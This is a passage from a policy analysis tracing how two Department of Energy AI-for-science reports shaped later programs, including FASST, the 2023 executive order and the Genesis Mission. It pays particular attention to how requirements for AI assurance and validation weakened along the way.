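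Chapter 12 also comes closer to a problem the 2020 report missed, which is that a system may pursue its goal in a way its designers never intended. The chapter notes that it is hard to define the right objective for a system that makes discoveries on its own, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to learning, not as a source of danger. For systems that control equipment, it proposes physical limits on what the AI can do, so that a confident mistake doesn't become a catastrophe. These limits partly fill the gap left by the 2020 report's vision of facilities running without a human in the loop, but the chapter still has nothing on how an operator would interrupt such a system.

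### Is DOE "uniquely suited" to this work?

The executive summary of Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science, Energy, and Security Report 2023* (2023) describes DOE's assets as "uniquely suited to address new, AI-related challenges faced by society today". This combines the modest claim that the laboratories are the right place to make AI reliable for DOE's own missions with the much bigger claim that DOE should lead the country on what the report calls "responsible AI". *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI* (Thomas, 2023), Livermore's notice of the report, is roughly as modest as the first claim. It describes a plan for the Office of Science and NNSA to expand their scientific use of AI.

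The modest claim is convincing. The laboratories hold weapons data that outsiders can't see, and they have spent decades validating simulations that stand in for nuclear tests. Companies have little reason to do this work for such a small customer. For example, NNSA needs radiation-resistant chips, but a large commercial factory would make about 100,000 times as many chips as the agency needs. But Chapter 12 compares DOE with companies that sort photographs and interpret voice commands, which makes the case look easier than it is. Makers of aircraft and medical devices would have been a better comparison, because they also have to show that their software is safe.

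The evidence for national leadership is much weaker. The executive summary lists the public's concerns as errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs. DOE's experience with uncertainty is relevant to errors but gives little reason to expect leadership on the other four. Chapter 16 shows that DOE was still looking for an ethics framework of its own.

Computing power is a better argument, though the 2023 report overstates it. The report says that two DOE supercomputers would together have nearly five times the capacity of the system OpenAI used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing the training took, so this was at best an estimate. DOE's machines also serve many other projects, and according to Chapter 17, the new AI work could "overwhelm" them. Elsewhere, the report acknowledges that industry leads many of the main trends in AI and is drawing talent away from the laboratories.

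All six committee members and 38 of the 39 key contributors worked for DOE laboratories, which would receive much of the money, so they also had an interest in the answer. The exception was Mary Ann Leung of the Sustainable Horizons Institute. Chapter 16 presents the institute's program linking students and faculty with the laboratories as a success. The report calls for several research campaigns, each with hundreds of participants and on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project. The American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, FYI, noted that, according to the report, building foundation models for science and security would take a "moonshot" level of effort.

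This doesn't make the claim false, since the people who know most about validating weapons simulations are bound to work at the weapons laboratories, but it probably affected what they chose to emphasize. The "Risks" passages in Chapter 10 are almost entirely about rivals getting ahead or costs rising if DOE fails to invest. They have very little on what would happen if NNSA relied on a model that turned out to be wrong.

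## What later Department of Energy programs took up

The best evidence that the 2020 and 2023 reports influenced a later program is a document that cites them or an official who credits them. The next best is that the same people worked on the reports and the program, since they could have carried ideas from one to the other. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because by 2023 many people wanted more computing, better data and AI they could trust. Even a citation shows only that somebody knew of a report, and the program might have looked the same without it.

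### The advisers' report of September 2020

Within a year, a subcommittee of DOE's outside computing advisers produced the first document to build on the town halls. The director of the Office of Science had asked the advisers what AI could do for the office's research and how to pursue it. The subcommittee, led by Tony Hey of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain, first met in February 2020, and the meeting included a session with the organizers of the town halls. The Department of Energy (2020) published the final draft of the subcommittee's report that September.

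The subcommittee recommended a ten-year AI program similar in size to the exascale effort, organized around applications, algorithms, software and hardware. It also wanted the Office of Science to connect scientific instruments directly to AI computing, train and keep more specialists, and work with other agencies and countries.

The subcommittee cited the 2020 report and evidently borrowed from it. The subcommittee's statement that applying machine learning "remains predominantly an art" repeats Chapter 10 word for word. Its requests on surrogate models, including the limits of generalization and proofs about interpolation and extrapolation, also closely resemble the chapter's.

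The subcommittee therefore kept most of what the chapter called assurance. It wanted AI methods with "provable correctness and performance", because in much of science and engineering "the price of being wrong is high". It also asked when releasing a model trained on secret data would amount to a security breach, since people can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data from a finished model. That question matters especially to a weapons laboratory. But these requests were scattered through a list of 19 research areas within one of the four themes, and none had its own budget.

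Livermore's connection to the subcommittee was Fred Streitz, who sat on it as chief scientist of DOE's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office. According to the Krell Institute's *Frederick H. Streitz*, he had held several technical leadership posts at Livermore and helped create the DOE office. His membership is weak evidence of Livermore's influence because he was there for the department. Besides drawing on the town halls, the subcommittee noted that the president's science advisers had already recommended an AI program of this kind.

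DOE does not seem to have started a program on that scale, because three years later the laboratories were still asking for one.

### The 2023 report and FASST

In September 2023, four months after the second report came out, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk told senators that it was the culmination of five years of work with people across the field (Rev, *Senate Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Competitiveness Transcript*, 2023). He said DOE had "translated this feedback into a specific proposal" called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). His testimony is the strongest link between either report and a later program. But Turk was asking Congress to support the proposal, and it helped to present it as something the research community had requested.

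Rick Stevens, who had co-chaired the town halls, testified alongside Turk. In October he presented the case again with one colleague from each of the five other laboratories, including Rob Neely of Livermore. In the slides, *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, Stevens, Carter and colleagues called the 2023 report a "blueprint" for a department-wide effort. The last slide's title differed from FASST's name by a word at most.

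One of the October slides calls for research toward "trusted, assured AI models in DOE", and another lists "Foundation, Assured AI" among the six themes of the 2022 workshops. In a shorter version from the same month, Stevens and colleagues leave out "Assured" and list the theme as "Foundation AI". They may have cut the word to save space, and the shorter version still has a slide on responsible AI.

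DOE published a four-part roadmap for FASST in July 2024. It planned to prepare scientific data for AI, build computers, develop models, and apply them. Assurance was part of model development, which DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (2024) headed "Safe, secure, trustworthy science-based models". The department would test the models it built and study large ones closely enough to "predict and manage emergent behaviors", meaning abilities or tendencies that nobody had planned. That would have made assurance a separate line of work. In September 2024, however, DOE still described FASST as "proposed" and was collecting public comments until November 11, six days after the presidential election.

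The money depended on a bill by Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski. Utility Dive, a trade news site, put the amount at $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion that the Exascale Computing Project had cost over seven years. At a September 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), Manchin said the bill would create research hubs at the laboratories, check the safety of new large language models and set up a program to evaluate security risks. The bill had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so it lapsed. Even if it had passed, Congress would have had to provide the money in separate spending bills.

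### The duty to test models

DOE could begin testing AI systems before FASST. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI that assigned tasks to more than 20 agencies. It required DOE to set up an office to coordinate its AI work, which DOE did that December. DOE also had to make testbeds available (computers and facilities where people can try out AI systems) and evaluate whether models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats.

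The order required DOE to evaluate AI, which its researchers had previously only recommended. But the order's tests only loosely resemble what the two reports had requested. The reports mostly called for checking whether a model's answers were right, while the order focused on what people might do with them. A surrogate model that correctly predicts when a metal part will crack is trustworthy in the 2020 report's sense, but correct answers can also be dangerous, such as a chatbot's explanation of how to make a nerve agent.

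The concern about misuse had other sources. At the 2023 hearing, Manchin described an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with no scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens. Turk told the same hearing that DOE could help by "red-teaming" models, or attacking them to find their weaknesses.

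President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the order's testing requirement but did not forbid the laboratories from continuing to test.

### The Genesis Mission

Ten months later, on November 24, 2025, Trump signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project and instructs DOE to combine its supercomputers, data, AI models and automated laboratories into a single American Science and Security Platform. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

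The order provided no money, and funding has come in stages. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reported that DOE announced $320 million in December 2025 for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories. A $293 million competition in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions, and in July the department chose 278 projects. The largest award was $60 million over three years for Prometheus, which will use AI to design, license and run nuclear reactors. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) also reported a White House figure of $5 billion in federal commitments. That figure is hard to compare with FASST's $12 billion without knowing how many years it covers. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that DOE announced another $159 million in October for larger, second-phase projects.

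The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), issued for the first anniversary, reports 297 projects at 369 institutions, 33 national challenges, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. DOE also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into service in less than a year.

In June 2026 Gil told Axios that Genesis would need more money from Congress and a bipartisan law to last (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Without that law, the mission rests mainly on an executive order, which a later president could revoke as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. In a November interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

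### Livermore's people in Genesis

Brian Spears, who led Livermore's fusion forecasting, is the mission's technical director. The Krell Institute's *Brian Spears* confirms the post and says he previously led AI strategy at Livermore. *A National Security AI Platform* (Bremer, 2026), a set of slides by Peer-Timo Bremer, who directs Livermore's AI Innovation Incubator, lists 17 people in the mission's technical leadership as of February 2026. Three are from Livermore: Spears, operations officer Jeffrey Hittinger and executive officer Cameron Cornell.

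At least five of the 17 had taken part in the town halls or the 2022 workshops. They are Spears, Spears's deputy Stevens, Hittinger, Earl Lawrence of Los Alamos, and Ana Kupresanin, who is now listed under Berkeley. Lawrence helps lead the work on models, and Kupresanin helps lead the work on data. Neither the order nor Bremer's slides cite the 2020 or 2023 report, so the participation of these five people is the best evidence of a link.

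Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia supply three leaders each, or nine of the 17. Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge, which supplied most of the 2020 report's writing team, now have one each.

Livermore also contributes computing, secure networks, staff training and rules for handling data, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*. In the same account, Lori Diachin, the laboratory's second-ranking computing official, who registered for the 2019 town halls, warns: "You can't necessarily trust what's coming out of an AI model." Diachin's answer is that "the buck has to stop with the human."

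### What became of assurance in Genesis

The order is strict about security. DOE must vet users, protect classified data, and hold outside partners to its rules on cybersecurity and exports. The order has no comparable rule about accuracy and doesn't require anyone to validate an AI model before researchers rely on it. The closest it comes to meeting the reports' requests is an instruction to track where data and models came from, which was also recommended in the 2023 report's NNSA chapter. DOE must report to the president every year on the platform's status, users, partnerships and scientific results, but not on the AI's error rate. If officials measure productivity by counting papers and prototypes, unreliable results could make the mission look more successful.

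LawAI, a legal research group, described the order as an opportunity to modernize oversight of research that people could misuse, but the order itself does not modernize that oversight.

Bremer's slides go further, listing a step in which the platform "simulates, verifies, and quantifies uncertainty" before it prepares an experiment. This check is useful because a simulation can rule out a bad design before anyone builds it. But the slides don't specify how much uncertainty is too much, or who would check the simulation if it were itself an AI surrogate. *The Genesis Mission*, a talk abstract by Spears (2026), refers to "trusted data" and "governed" interfaces, also without specifying what would make the data trustworthy or who would govern the interfaces.

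These gaps will matter more as the platform becomes more independent. The slides schedule a basic working version for fiscal year 2026, research loops that run by themselves for 2027, and a platform that improves itself while AI agents run facilities for 2028. The 2020 report predicted that AI would direct DOE facilities without a human in the loop within ten years, so the Genesis schedule is about two years ahead of that prediction. The 2026 plans include a "cyber and security review" and "risk acceptance", in which an official agrees to proceed despite the remaining risks. The plans for 2027 and 2028 list no equivalent review of whether the AI's results are correct.

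It is hard to see how Diachin's principle would work for the workflows described in the slides, in which more than 100 agents run for several days. If 100 agents each took one action a minute for three days, they would take 432,000 actions, and a person who spent one minute checking each would need more than three working years. Staff would have to check a sample or rely on automated checks, and somebody would have to show that those checks work. The 2020 report called for this kind of research. DOE is also paying for models that are harder to assure than those Chapter 10 mainly discussed. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* says that the ModCon consortium, for which Argonne received $30 million, will build "self-improving AI models". Chapter 10 left open how to keep such models validated.

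### Other explanations

The table grades each link by the best evidence for it.

| Program | Link to the reports | What became of assurance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' report, 2020 | Cites the 2020 report and reuses its wording | Research needs with no budget of their own | Laboratories still asking for a program in 2023 |
| FASST, 2023–2024 | DOE's deputy secretary credited the 2023 report | A planned line of work | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
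| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Loose resemblance | A duty to test, aimed largely at misuse | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 onward | Several of the same people | A platform function; only security is a condition | Funded, but no law of its own |

ChatGPT probably did more than either report to attract political attention. When Stevens and colleagues listed what had changed between 2019 and 2022, they put language models like ChatGPT first. The bill's safety checks on new language models also reflect the public debate of 2023 more than the 2022 workshops, which took place before ChatGPT came out.

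Competition with China was an even more constant theme. Manchin told the 2023 hearing that China's annual investment in AI would pass $26 billion by 2026, compared with about $3.3 billion in current US government spending. The Chinese figure probably includes private money, in which case the comparison exaggerates the gap. A year later Manchin showed senators a chart of each country's share of high-quality AI research papers, with China at 37% and the United States at 13%, but described it as a measure of capability. The Genesis order opens with a "race for global technology dominance", and *The Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, names China's scientific progress as one reason for the mission's ambition.

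In its own account of Genesis, Livermore traces the approach to another origin, the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers combined AI and simulation to design and test antibodies faster. Neely, who had sat on the 2023 report's program committee, says the work gave him a glimpse of how AI, simulation and experiments could continuously inform one another.

Changes of administration best explain what happened to assurance. The advisers proposed a large DOE program for AI in science during Trump's first term, Turk proposed one under Biden, and Trump launched one in his second term. All three plans involved supercomputers, scientific data and large experimental facilities, which DOE already had and both parties were willing to support. Safety testing was much more closely tied to Biden's order and FASST, and it lost that backing when they ended.

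The reports explain the design of these programs better than their timing. In 2020 the advisers asked for a ten-year program, but Genesis began five years later, after the release of ChatGPT and two changes of president. By then, several of the people who would run it had spent years working out what such a program should do.
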